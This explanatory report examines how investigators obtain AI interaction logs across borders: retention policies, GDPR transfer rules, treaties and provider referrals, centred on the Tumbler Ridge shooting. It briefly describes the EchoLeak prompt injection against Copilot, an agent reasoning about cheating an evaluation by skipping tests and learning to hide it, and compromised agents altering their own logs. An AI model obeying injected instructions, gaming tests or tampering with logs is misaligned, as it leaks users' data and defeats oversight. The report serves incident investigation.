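# Cross-border access to AI interaction logs for safety investigations and incident response

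## AI interaction logs, who keeps them, and the rules on sending them abroad

An AI interaction log is the stored record of an exchange with an AI system. It contains what the user typed and what the system answered. It also includes the model's written reasoning, its calls to other software, the times and the account details, if the company that runs the system keeps them. Police read these logs to investigate crimes, regulators to check whether a product complies with the law, and engineers to find out why a system did something harmful. The company that runs the system, called the provider, normally holds the log, and for much of the world that company is foreign.

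Suppose a man in Seoul plans a crime with the help of a chatbot run by a San Francisco company, which keeps the conversations on a server in Dublin. Korean, US and EU law may all affect whether the Korean police can read them. Korean law gives the police their powers, but those powers stop at the border. US law governs the company, and the Stored Communications Act (SCA), a US statute, limits when certain online services may disclose what their users wrote. EU law may apply too, because a business established in Ireland operates the server. The server's location often matters least, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 made explicit in US law that a provider under US jurisdiction must produce data it controls, wherever the data is stored.

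A request for AI interaction logs held in another country can fail for less obvious reasons than privacy law and the rules on sending data abroad. The company may have deleted the logs or never made any, another firm may hold them, or the body requesting them may have no power to compel disclosure.

### What a log contains

Even a plain chatbot's interaction record includes more than the transcript. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, a comparison of five consumer chatbots, Christakis (2026) counts as interaction data the prompts and answers, uploaded files, voice recordings, device identifiers, IP addresses, rough location, facts that a "memory" feature stores about the user, and flags that abuse detectors attach to a conversation. The transcript shows what the user asked for and received, and the flags can show what the provider's systems detected and when.

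Account details tie a log to a person, and sometimes they are the only part the police lack. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) analysed a US warrant to OpenAI for details of the account that had entered one specific prompt and received two specific answers. The user had already passed that text to an undercover officer, so a de-identified log, one without names and other direct identifiers, would have given the investigators almost no new information.

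AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a browser, an email account or a programming environment, leave more records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides what an investigator needs into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools.

The activity log covers every input and output of the model and of the software around it. That includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, any web page or email the agent read, the model's reasoning, its actions, and the timestamps. An investigator can use the log to tell whether a harmful instruction came from the user, the developer or a stranger's web page, even when the three cases look the same from the outside. The model's reasoning is useful evidence but not always reliable. Ezell and colleagues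 cite an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping software tests. They also cite evidence that such reasoning does not always match the process behind the final answer, and that developers who penalise a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating.

System documentation covers the exact model version, the training methods, the run settings and a log of changes between versions. In serious cases investigators may also need access to the model itself to rerun the incident. Conversation logs cannot replace this documentation and access, however many are collected. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, overly flattering. User logs would have shown the flattery but not its cause, which, as far as OpenAI could work out, was several training changes that had each looked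 beneficial alone.

Tool information records which outside services the agent could use, with what permissions, what state they were in before and after, and what errors they returned. Some of this information never reaches the activity log. For example, if an agent browses by looking at screenshots, the log may not show that its user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Perhaps only the user or the company behind the tool knows about it.

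Ezell and colleagues apply their scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak confidential data without the user doing anything. The public advisories showed that Copilot's filters had missed the hostile text, but not whether the model had mistaken it for a genuine request or had recognised it as hostile and complied anyway. These two faults probably need different repairs. To tell which occurred, an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the change log for Copilot's defences.

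Some of this evidence exists only while the agent is running. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, gathered the views of 23 experts on reporting attacks against agents. They point out that manipulated text may sit in an agent's context, the material the model can draw on at a given step, only before or during the run, and be gone by the time anyone looks. So they want operators to store the full context in tamper-proof form as the run proceeds. They would add several things to the earlier list:

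- every read and write of the agent's memory, since an attacker can plant something there for later;
- whose identity and permissions the agent was using at each step, and who delegated the task to it;
- the messages that agents and sub-agents sent one another.

Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that a compromised agent may alter its own logs. If nobody captured the context at the time, a court order cannot recover it, even when the investigator and the operator are in the same city. Capturing it creates a very large store of sensitive data, which is hard to reconcile with privacy law's duty to collect no more than necessary. Pustozerova and colleagues do not resolve that trade-off or the question of how the law should treat an agent that acts in several countries at once.

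### How long providers keep logs

Retention means how long a provider keeps logs, under its own policy or because a law requires it. The periods below applied in November 2026. The consumer periods come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). The business periods come from OpenAI's guide for developers and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *Covered Models*, a page on its most capable systems. An API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model.

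| Service | Normal period | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons |
| Claude, consumer plans (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training; 2 years for flagged chats and 7 for their safety scores |
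| Gemini apps (Google) | 18 months, adjustable to 3 months, 36 months or no limit | 72 hours for temporary chats; up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
| OpenAI API (OpenAI) | Abuse-monitoring logs up to 30 days | Some features store content until the customer deletes it |
| Claude API (Anthropic) | Up to 30 days | 2 years for flagged content and 7 for its safety scores |
| OpenAI API with zero data retention (OpenAI) | No prompts or answers, on eligible features | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material; OpenAI can withdraw the option for particular models and customers |
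| Claude Fable and Mythos models (Anthropic) | At least 30 days, on every platform | Zero retention for eligible customers, for a limited time |

Anthropic's retention periods make misuse easier to investigate than malfunction. If its detectors flag a conversation as misuse, Anthropic keeps the text for two years. But an agent that does damage while carrying out an innocent request may not trigger a detector, in which case Anthropic deletes the API log within a month.

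Zero data retention is a contract term under which the provider discards prompts and answers once it has processed them. It appeals to banks, hospitals and law firms because they handle confidential information. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that it may make a full investigation impossible, and suggest strictly limiting who can get it. OpenAI still keeps administrative audit logs for these customers, which record events such as new users and changed access keys. These could show an investigator who had access, but not what the model did.

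### When somebody other than the provider holds the log

A company that builds a product on another firm's model keeps its own records for as long as it chooses. The model's provider sees the traffic from that company's account but may not know who the end user is. An investigator who wants both the user's name and the model's inputs may have to approach two companies in two countries.

A cloud company, rather than the model's developer, may hold the logs. When customers use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, Microsoft stores the prompts for up to 30 days and OpenAI has no access to them, according to a reply on the support forum Microsoft Q&A (2025). OpenAI therefore could not produce them even under a valid order. Tools add further holders, and OpenAI tells developers that whatever an agent sends to a third party's server falls under that third party's retention policy.

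During 2026 the leading companies began to move custody of logs to the customer. Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention minimum with Claude Fable 5 in June because some misuse is visible only across many requests, but regulated firms objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September, offered them an alternative in which the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, automated systems scan it, and alerts go to the customer's staff. OpenAI had previewed a similar arrangement in August. Under OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer holds either the content or the encryption keys, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. Both designs keep a log for a time, which is better for an investigator than zero retention. But the investigator now has to ask the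 customer, such as a bank or a hospital, which may have reasons not to volunteer the log if its own AI agent caused the harm.

Where logs are stored is a separate question from who keeps them. OpenAI lets business customers choose among ten storage regions, but it offers processing within the region in only three: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. Account information, usage data and other metadata can be kept outside the chosen region. For most regions outside the United States, the customer must also adopt a setting that removes its content from the abuse-monitoring logs, with rare exceptions for images and files. A British customer that chooses storage in Britain therefore also agrees that OpenAI will keep less of its content.

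Abdalla (2026) also reports, in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, that what a government can obtain depends on whether the company kept the data and whether it can link the data to a user. This comes from discussions at the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and civil society groups.

### Who asks for logs, and who can insist

Christakis (2026), in the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, describes four ways a user can lose control of a conversation. The provider can refer it to the police, the state can compel the provider to disclose it, an opponent in a lawsuit can obtain it, or a data breach can expose it. He writes mainly about US law and risk to the user. His list includes no separate route for a foreign body that wants to learn why a system failed.

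Police can compel a provider within their own jurisdiction to hand over logs. In the United States they need a warrant for the content of chats, as the digital-rights group EFF emphasises. How the Stored Communications Act applies to chatbots is less settled. Stanford CIS (2026) read the wording of one warrant as a sign that the government puts OpenAI in at least one category of service covered by the Act, but acknowledged that the agent may have copied a template meant for email. Foreign police can ask the company for voluntary disclosure in an emergency. Otherwise they need a treaty or an agreement between governments.

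Data protection regulators in the EU can order a company to give them information and access to personal data. These orders are easiest to enforce where the company has an office and assets. Google provides Gemini through an Irish company in the European Economic Area and Switzerland and through a US company everywhere else, so the company responsible for the service to European users is in the EU. The European Commission's AI Office, a newer regulator, can demand documents and information from the makers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

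**AI safety institutes**, the government bodies that test advanced systems, can mostly only ask companies for interaction logs. The UK and US institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Such collaborations depend on the company's consent, but Ezell and colleagues suggest them as a template for incident investigators.

**Other companies**, such as the victim of an attack carried out by an AI agent, can also only ask for the records, unless a contract gives them a right to them or they sue. **Litigants** are in a far stronger position because a court can order disclosure. In a copyright case, a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give its opponents 20 million ChatGPT conversations, most of them from people with no part in the dispute. A US federal court may also order evidence for use in a foreign lawsuit if a party to that lawsuit asks. A newspaper with a copyright claim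 can therefore have more power to obtain chatbot logs than a government AI safety institute.

### The GDPR's rules on sending data abroad

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Most activity logs qualify, and a de-identified log usually does too if its content can still identify someone. Change logs, tool versions and technical documentation are mostly not personal data, so the GDPR seldom prevents a foreign investigator from getting them, though trade secrecy may.

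Chapter V of the regulation sets conditions for transfers, and a transfer needs one body to pass the data to another in a country outside the European Economic Area. A Parisian who types straight into a service run from abroad has not made a transfer in this sense, according to the European Data Protection Board, the body that brings the national regulators together. The provider's Irish subsidiary makes one when it passes her chats to a foreign ministry. It has these routes:

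1. **An adequacy decision** (Article 45). The European Commission finds that a country protects personal data to an essentially equivalent standard, and data may then go there without further authorisation. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom have such decisions. A 2023 decision covers US companies that certify to a set of privacy principles, but not US agencies that ask for logs.
2. **Contract clauses** (Article 46). The recipient signs standard terms that the Commission has approved. Companies use them constantly between themselves. A police force is unlikely to sign.
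3. **Arrangements between authorities** (also Article 46). Public bodies can exchange data under a binding agreement, or under a non-binding administrative arrangement that gives individuals enforceable rights and that a data protection regulator has authorised. Securities regulators have had an arrangement of this kind since 2019, and AI regulators could copy it.
4. **The exceptions** (Article 49). Without any of the above, a transfer may still go ahead if, for example, the person has explicitly consented, or if it is necessary for important reasons of public interest, for legal claims, or to protect someone's life.

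The Board reads the exceptions narrowly. EU or national law must recognise the public interest in question, so a foreign government's interest is not enough by itself. The exception for protecting life applies only where the person the data is about is physically or legally unable to consent. It therefore suits the case of an unconscious patient but fits poorly where a user threatens to kill others, because that user can consent but will not. A provider in that position would more naturally rely on the public interest exception.

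Under Article 48, a judgment or administrative decision from outside the EU that requires a company to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A clause in the article leaves the other grounds for transfer in Chapter V untouched, so a company may still be able to cooperate without a treaty. The Board's guidelines, which it completed in June 2025, rely on that clause.

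Under the guidelines, the company must first have a lawful basis for disclosing the data, and then a transfer route. An international agreement may supply both. Without one, the foreign order does not count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, and the company has to find another basis, such as protecting life or, in exceptional cases, its own legitimate interests. In the Seoul example, the adequacy decision for South Korea could provide the transfer route, but the Irish company would still need a lawful basis and could be fined if it judged wrongly. A cautious legal department may well refuse and tell the police to use the treaty. Article 48 probably prevents more disclosures by making companies cautious than by strictly prohibiting them.

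The rules above cover requests to companies. When a police force in the EU sends data to a police force abroad, a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, applies and sets its own transfer rules.

### Data localisation

People use "data localisation" for three quite different duties.

The mildest rules on sending data abroad only require companies to keep a copy in the country. Russia's 2015 rules, for example, required companies to store Russian citizens' personal data in databases inside the country but let them send copies abroad. Such a requirement helps local police without reducing foreign police's access to the data.

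A stricter rule requires data to be stored only in the home country. India's central bank adopted one for payment data in 2018, though data on the foreign leg of a cross-border payment may also be stored abroad. A similar rule for AI logs could hamper the provider's own safety staff, who may need to compare accounts from many countries to spot a coordinated attack.

The third duty, a blocking rule, is the one that directly stops an investigator abroad. It forbids a company to give data to a foreign authority without permission from its own government or a treaty. China's Data Security Law of 2021 applies such a rule to all data stored in China, whether or not it concerns a person, so it would cover the technical documents that the GDPR does not restrict. The SCA can similarly prevent foreign police from getting the content of messages from a US provider.

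### How mutual legal assistance works

Mutual legal assistance is the procedure by which one state obtains evidence for another. If the Korean police used it, their request would proceed as follows.

1. The investigators describe the crime, the account and the records they want, and explain how the records bear on the case.
2. South Korea's justice ministry, the central authority under its treaty with the United States, checks the request and sends it to the US Department of Justice.
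3. Lawyers at the department check it against the treaty and US law. For the content of chats they need probable cause, a US standard that foreign police often fail to meet at the first attempt. The request then goes back for more facts.
4. A US prosecutor applies to a federal judge for a warrant.
5. The authorities serve the warrant on the company, which searches its systems and produces what it has.
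6. US officials review the material and send it to Seoul through the same two ministries.

In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama put the average time for requests to the United States at about ten months. Logs kept for only 30 days would be deleted long before then, so competent investigators first ask for the particular logs to be preserved while the request is processed. This works only if the preservation request names the right account at the right company before the deletion date, and it cannot recover logs that a zero-retention service never stored.

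These treaties also generally serve only criminal cases, a limit that matters more for AI safety than the procedure's slowness. If an agent wipes a hospital's records because of a malfunction and nobody suspects a crime, a safety institute abroad cannot begin the procedure.

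## Referrals by a provider to police abroad: Tumbler Ridge and Strasbourg

Police can use a treaty only if they know there is something to ask for. When a user describes a planned attack to a chatbot, the provider may be the only one who knows, and it has to decide whether to tell the police. A report it makes on its own initiative is called a referral. In June 2025 OpenAI decided not to refer a user to the police, and the following February that user killed eight people in Canada. In April 2026 a French user's messages to ChatGPT reached the police, who sent an armed unit to arrest him and found no weapon.

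### Tumbler Ridge

Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, The Decoder reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. An automated system flagged the account and OpenAI sent it to human review. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O’Leary (2026), later wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to inform the police. OpenAI found a violation and closed the account, but it did not inform the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

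About a dozen OpenAI employees had discussed alerting Canadian police before management decided against it. So OpenAI's detection worked the first time. Software found the account, people read the messages, and staff knew which country's police they would be calling. But OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who come back later missed a second account that Van Rootselaar used.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia. She then killed a teaching assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at the nearby school before killing herself. The attack injured about 25 others, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, about eight months after it had closed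 her first account. It discovered her second account once her name was public, and reported that to the RCMP too.

It is hard to say what a referral in June would have changed. The RCMP had already dealt with Van Rootselaar over her mental health, The Republic reported. A warning from OpenAI might have led officers to take her more seriously, or they might have recorded it as one more contact of the same kind. An outsider would need to read the messages to judge how alarming they were. British Columbia was still trying to get them from OpenAI when it sued the company in September, Weichel reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026).

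### Strasbourg and the route through the FBI

On 3 April 2026 the RAID, an elite armed unit of the French police, arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg. He had asked ChatGPT for help getting a gun to kill an agent of the CIA, Mossad or France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI. *FBI Flag of ChatGPT Threat Leads to RAID Arrest in Strasbourg*, a short Particle.news digest of other outlets' reporting, is the fullest account of how the police learned of this. According to this digest, the FBI detected the exchange and alerted the French authorities through Pharos, the French state's website for reporting illegal online material. Officers who searched his home found no weapon. Prosecutors dropped the case because he had done nothing beyond asking an AI questions. He had a psychiatric history and went from custody to a hospital against his will.

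How the FBI learned of the messages is uncertain. It does not normally see private ChatGPT conversations, so OpenAI probably told it. Particle.news points to OpenAI's policy of escalating serious and imminent dangers as a likely explanation, but this is an inference from the policy, not a statement by OpenAI or the FBI. The digest gives no date for the messages, so the delay between the man's questions and his arrest is unknown.

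A Brazilian case makes the inference more plausible. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) relays a BBC report that police accused a farmer of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, how to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI gave information about him to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

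### What the law allows in an emergency

US law permits but does not require a provider to warn the authorities. The SCA allows disclosure without a warrant if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The person in danger can be anywhere in the world.

But the exception covers disclosure only to a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as a federal, state or local body in the United States, so the RCMP and the French police do not qualify. This probably explains why providers send warnings through the FBI, which can receive a user's messages under the exception and then alert its counterparts abroad.

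The restriction applies only to the contents of messages. A provider may give account records, such as a name, an email address or an IP address, to a foreign police force even without an emergency. But the Act defines "contents" to include any information about the meaning of a message, so a summary counts too. On a strict reading of the exception, OpenAI could have told the FBI everything but could have told the RCMP only who the user was, not why it was worried about her.

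OpenAI would have had arguments against that strict reading. It is unclear whether the SCA covers chatbots at all, and the Act allows disclosure with the consent of the sender or the intended recipient. OpenAI could say that users consented when they accepted its terms, or that it is the intended recipient of what they type to ChatGPT. A cautious lawyer would still prefer to report to the FBI than to police abroad.

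The GDPR also applies when the user is in France. OpenAI's Irish company, which provides ChatGPT in the European Economic Area, needs a lawful basis for disclosing the user's messages. Article 6 allows disclosure when it is necessary to protect the vital interests of the user "or of another natural person", such as an intended victim. The company could also rely on its legitimate interest in preventing a killing, if that interest outweighs the user's interests.

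If the Irish company calls the French police, the data stays inside the European Economic Area and Chapter V does not apply. If the warning goes through the FBI, the data leaves Europe and comes back, and the company needs a ground for the transfer to the American agency. The public interest exception could provide that ground, since French law recognises preventing murder as such an interest. Going through the FBI therefore makes European law harder to satisfy, even though it makes American law easier to satisfy.

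EU law may sometimes go further and require a report. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, obliges hosting services to tell the police promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The law was written mainly for services that store and share users' content, and it is debatable whether it covers private conversations with a chatbot.

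### Whether a privacy rule prevented the June 2025 referral

The GDPR was irrelevant to Tumbler Ridge, which involved a Canadian user and a US company, and data localisation played no part in the case. Canada's federal privacy statute allows a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, and to report a suspected crime to a government body on its own initiative. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* points out that the statute does not require companies to do either.

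US law is the only serious candidate for a legal limit on these referrals. OpenAI's threshold in June 2025 was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", which closely resembles the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act (SCA). A company that has concluded no attack is imminent has a weaker claim to that exception. The SCA may therefore have influenced where OpenAI set its threshold, and it would eventually constrain a provider that wanted to report every worrying user.

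But O'Leary cited no legal obstacle. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today, because the company has revised its criteria. *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, Inshorts' summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, does say that OpenAI's lawyers argued for users' privacy at an internal meeting about referrals. But it describes a disagreement about how often to alert the authorities, and mentions no law that forbade it. The evidence suggests that OpenAI did not alert the RCMP because it judged that the messages fell short of its own threshold for referral.

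### What OpenAI promised Canada

Solomon and three other ministers met OpenAI's representatives on 24 February 2026 and came away disappointed. In her letter two days later, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts on mental health, behaviour and law enforcement "several months ago" to refine its criteria. A user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI would consider a referral. She also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems, and referrals of distressed users to local support.

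Global News asked exactly when the new criteria had taken effect, and OpenAI did not answer. The date matters because, if OpenAI was already using the criteria before 10 February, it had a closed account on file that met its own standard for a referral, and nobody had gone back to check.

In early March Solomon spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by video. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, Solomon said Altman had agreed to review previously flagged cases under the new criteria and report any that qualified to the RCMP. OpenAI's spokesperson did not specifically confirm this. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that Solomon also said Altman had told him the review was already under way. OpenAI would also report on its systems for identifying high-risk users and consider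 how to involve Canadian experts in such cases.

Solomon asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine the new procedures. By 10 April, he said, it had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report (Karadeglija, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). The institute did not need a court order, but Solomon had warned OpenAI to protect children "or the hammer comes down". A safety institute that can only ask for access may therefore get more of it if a minister is threatening legislation. The protocols could show how OpenAI is supposed to decide, but assessing how its reviewers apply the criteria would also require examples of the conversations they had flagged.

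Later in April OpenAI published an outline of its process. Under OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the steps are as follows:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, scan users' content and behaviour for signs of harm.
2. Trained staff read the flagged material in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time.
3. If they see indicators of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and assesses the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
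4. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies law enforcement.

The wording of the threshold has barely changed since June 2025, but the amount of evidence OpenAI requires to meet it has changed. OpenAI's commitment also sounds firmer. An earlier policy, quoted by Futurism, said that OpenAI "may" refer an imminent threat to the police, while the April text says that it does. Outsiders cannot tell how OpenAI's reviewers would treat a borderline conversation, because the company has published neither its structured criteria nor worked examples.

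There is little public evidence of results. In April Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police, as Turki reported in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (2026). Solomon's account of the March call does not include the number of old cases sent to the RCMP. In September British Columbia accused OpenAI in a lawsuit of never delivering the reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). That is one side's allegation, and OpenAI's referral figures suggest that at least its practice has changed.

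### How many referrals OpenAI makes

Before the shooting, OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, according to the Wall Street Journal. It made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. At that pace it would make over 800 in a year, at least 25 times as many as before.

The increase is too large to be an accident, but its cause is unclear. OpenAI may have lowered its threshold, improved its detection, or counted differently. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not state in its 30 October post which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many users it had monitored. We therefore cannot tell whether any of the 200 were Canadian. Constantin (2026) writes in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, but Rijo found no commitment to break referrals down by country.

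OpenAI counts emergency requests from the police separately. According to its report on government requests, it received ten in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It disclosed data for 62 of the 75 requests for content that came with legal process, such as a search warrant. Emergency requests rose to 28 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Ten requests are too few to generalise from, and OpenAI does not explain the refusals, but police abroad should not assume that calling something an emergency will get them the logs.

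### The case for more referrals and the case against

David Eby, British Columbia's premier, argued after the letter that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", particularly when they face no consequences for missing them. He wanted a national standard for every AI company in Canada. The Tumbler Ridge case supports at least part of his argument, because OpenAI's staff had read the messages and disagreed about what to do, and a legal duty could have settled the question. A standard would also stop a dangerous user from escaping notice by switching to a company with a higher threshold.

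Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thinks that a lower, mandatory threshold could harm privacy. He told BetaKit that people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and that he sees no significant difference with a chatbot. The commentator Amber Mac rejects the comparison because chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. Her argument is a good reason to watch how chatbots respond to violent users but a weaker reason to report those users, since a person thinking aloud to a persuasive machine may be no closer to acting than one who writes an email.

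False alarms are a harder problem, because attackers are so rare. In an invented example, a service has 500 million users, of whom 500 are planning an attack. If its software catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 450 attackers and about 500,000 other people, or roughly 1,100 innocent users for each attacker. Human reviewers would dismiss most of the flags, but they have only text to go on and must tell a plan from a novel, a joke or a delusion. OpenAI has not published how often its reviewers miss a real plan or mistake something harmless for one. Futurism also warned that somebody could impersonate an enemy and type threats to get armed police sent to that person's door.

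The Strasbourg case can be used to argue for or against referrals. Supporters could say that the police checked on a disturbed man who wanted a gun, and that he ended up in medical care. Critics could say that he lost his liberty over questions to a chatbot that prosecutors did not consider enough for a case. An armed unit had arrested him and officers had searched his home before prosecutors reached that conclusion.

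A referral also avoids the warrant that US police would need if they sought the chats themselves. When OpenAI volunteers the chats, its employees, rather than a judge, decide what the police see. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over only what his client had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If he is right, investigators had to judge the man's intentions from only his side of the conversation.

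## Three demands for the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs

After the shooting, the RCMP, British Columbia's privacy commissioner and the people suing OpenAI each sought records of Van Rootselaar's exchanges with ChatGPT, which OpenAI held throughout.

| Who sought the logs | First step | Order | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCMP | 12 February: OpenAI asks for a police contact | 6 March: production order, with 14 days to comply | Not public |
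| B.C. privacy commissioner | Request for information after the shooting; investigation from June | September: order to produce the information | Court challenge by OpenAI in October; no outcome announced |
| Plaintiffs in California, including the B.C. government | By early September: victims and families have sued; 21 September: B.C. says it has filed too | 3 December: judge refuses to keep the logs sealed | Release set for 8 December, except material on weapons and explosives |

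The police had a judge's order 24 days after the shooting. The commissioner issued an order after about seven months, and the California ruling came after almost ten. But a company can ignore or contest an order, so these dates do not show when anyone received the logs.

### The police

OpenAI reached the police through a government official it was meeting about something else. On 11 February, the day after the shooting, the company met a B.C. government representative to discuss a possible Canadian office, as arranged weeks earlier. The next day OpenAI asked for a contact at the RCMP, and the province's director of policing put them in touch. According to the province, as reported in Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026), OpenAI did not tell anyone in the government that it might have evidence about the shooting.

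We know what followed mostly from the sworn statements that police file when they ask a judge for a warrant or production order. MacMahon and Holliday (2026) reported in August, in *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation*, that a group of media outlets had obtained hundreds of heavily redacted pages of these documents through the courts. On 15 February the FBI told the RCMP that OpenAI had located two accounts it believed were Van Rootselaar's, according to CJDC TV's *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response investigation*. The SCA would not have stopped OpenAI from also giving the account names to the RCMP directly, and OpenAI may have done so.

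On 21 February David Eby, the premier, said police were pursuing orders to preserve evidence held by digital services companies, including AI companies. He did not say which companies the orders would cover, but he called reports that OpenAI may have had related intelligence before the attack "profoundly disturbing". In Canada a preservation order lasts up to 90 days, which gives police time to apply for a production order.

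An officer named Paquin, from the RCMP's major crime unit for northern British Columbia, made that application. On 3 March he spoke to an OpenAI lawyer to learn how the company keeps users' prompts and the model's responses. Three days later a judge ordered OpenAI to produce the ChatGPT records from both accounts within 14 days, CFJC Today reported. Paquin had told the judge that, as far as he knew, OpenAI was not under investigation for the offence.

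The deadline was 20 March, and it is not public whether OpenAI met it. In July the RCMP said its investigation was still active (Hitchins, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation*).

A judge in British Columbia can sign such an order even if the company is in San Francisco. In a 2018 case about the classified-advertising site Craigslist, the province's Court of Appeal held that production orders can name companies that do business there only online. Enforcing one is harder. Geist points out in *Scoping in the Tech Giants* that a Canadian production order has no force outside Canada, so police typically use mutual legal assistance. He adds that the SCA requires an order from a US court for the content of communications.

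The RCMP could therefore have obtained the chats in several ways:

- OpenAI could have decided that the SCA does not cover ChatGPT and answered the Canadian order directly.
- It could have waited for a US warrant, which the RCMP could request through the treaty.
- The RCMP could have found some of the chats on Van Rootselaar's own devices, without OpenAI's help.

OpenAI's later conduct is weak evidence that it did not give the logs directly to the foreign police force. That autumn it urged a US court to consider the SCA as a reason to keep the logs secret, which would have been awkward to argue if it had already done so.

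In February, RCMP spokesman Kris Clark said officers were reviewing the content of her devices, along with her social media and online activity, CKOM reported. A phone that is still signed in to ChatGPT normally shows the user's past conversations, and Canadian police can search a phone in Canada under a Canadian warrant. But the phone probably would not show conversations from the account that OpenAI had closed in June 2025, and it could not show what OpenAI's reviewers had written about them.

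### The privacy commissioner

The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia enforces the province's privacy law for businesses. After press reports linked ChatGPT to the killings, the office asked OpenAI about its policies, its practices and Van Rootselaar's interactions with its applications. OpenAI did not comply, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to provide the information.

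OpenAI then asked the B.C. Supreme Court for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. OIPC's *Newsroom*, the commissioner's list of announcements, includes a 27 October release about the challenge but no outcome since.

According to La Presse Canadienne, the order covers the information the office had first requested. "Specific interactions" could well mean the transcripts, though a written description of the conversations might also satisfy that wording. OpenAI's challenge may be narrower than the order. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) describes the challenge as directed at the office's request for "certain documents", so OpenAI may not object to explaining its general policies.

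The commissioner's office is investigating how ChatGPT uses personal information in its answers, including details from online content and from interactions with other users. It is examining whether that use is appropriate, given that the answers might influence someone's behaviour. The investigation does not cover whether OpenAI should have called the police. Here privacy law is the commissioner's legal basis for demanding the logs, rather than an obstacle to getting them.

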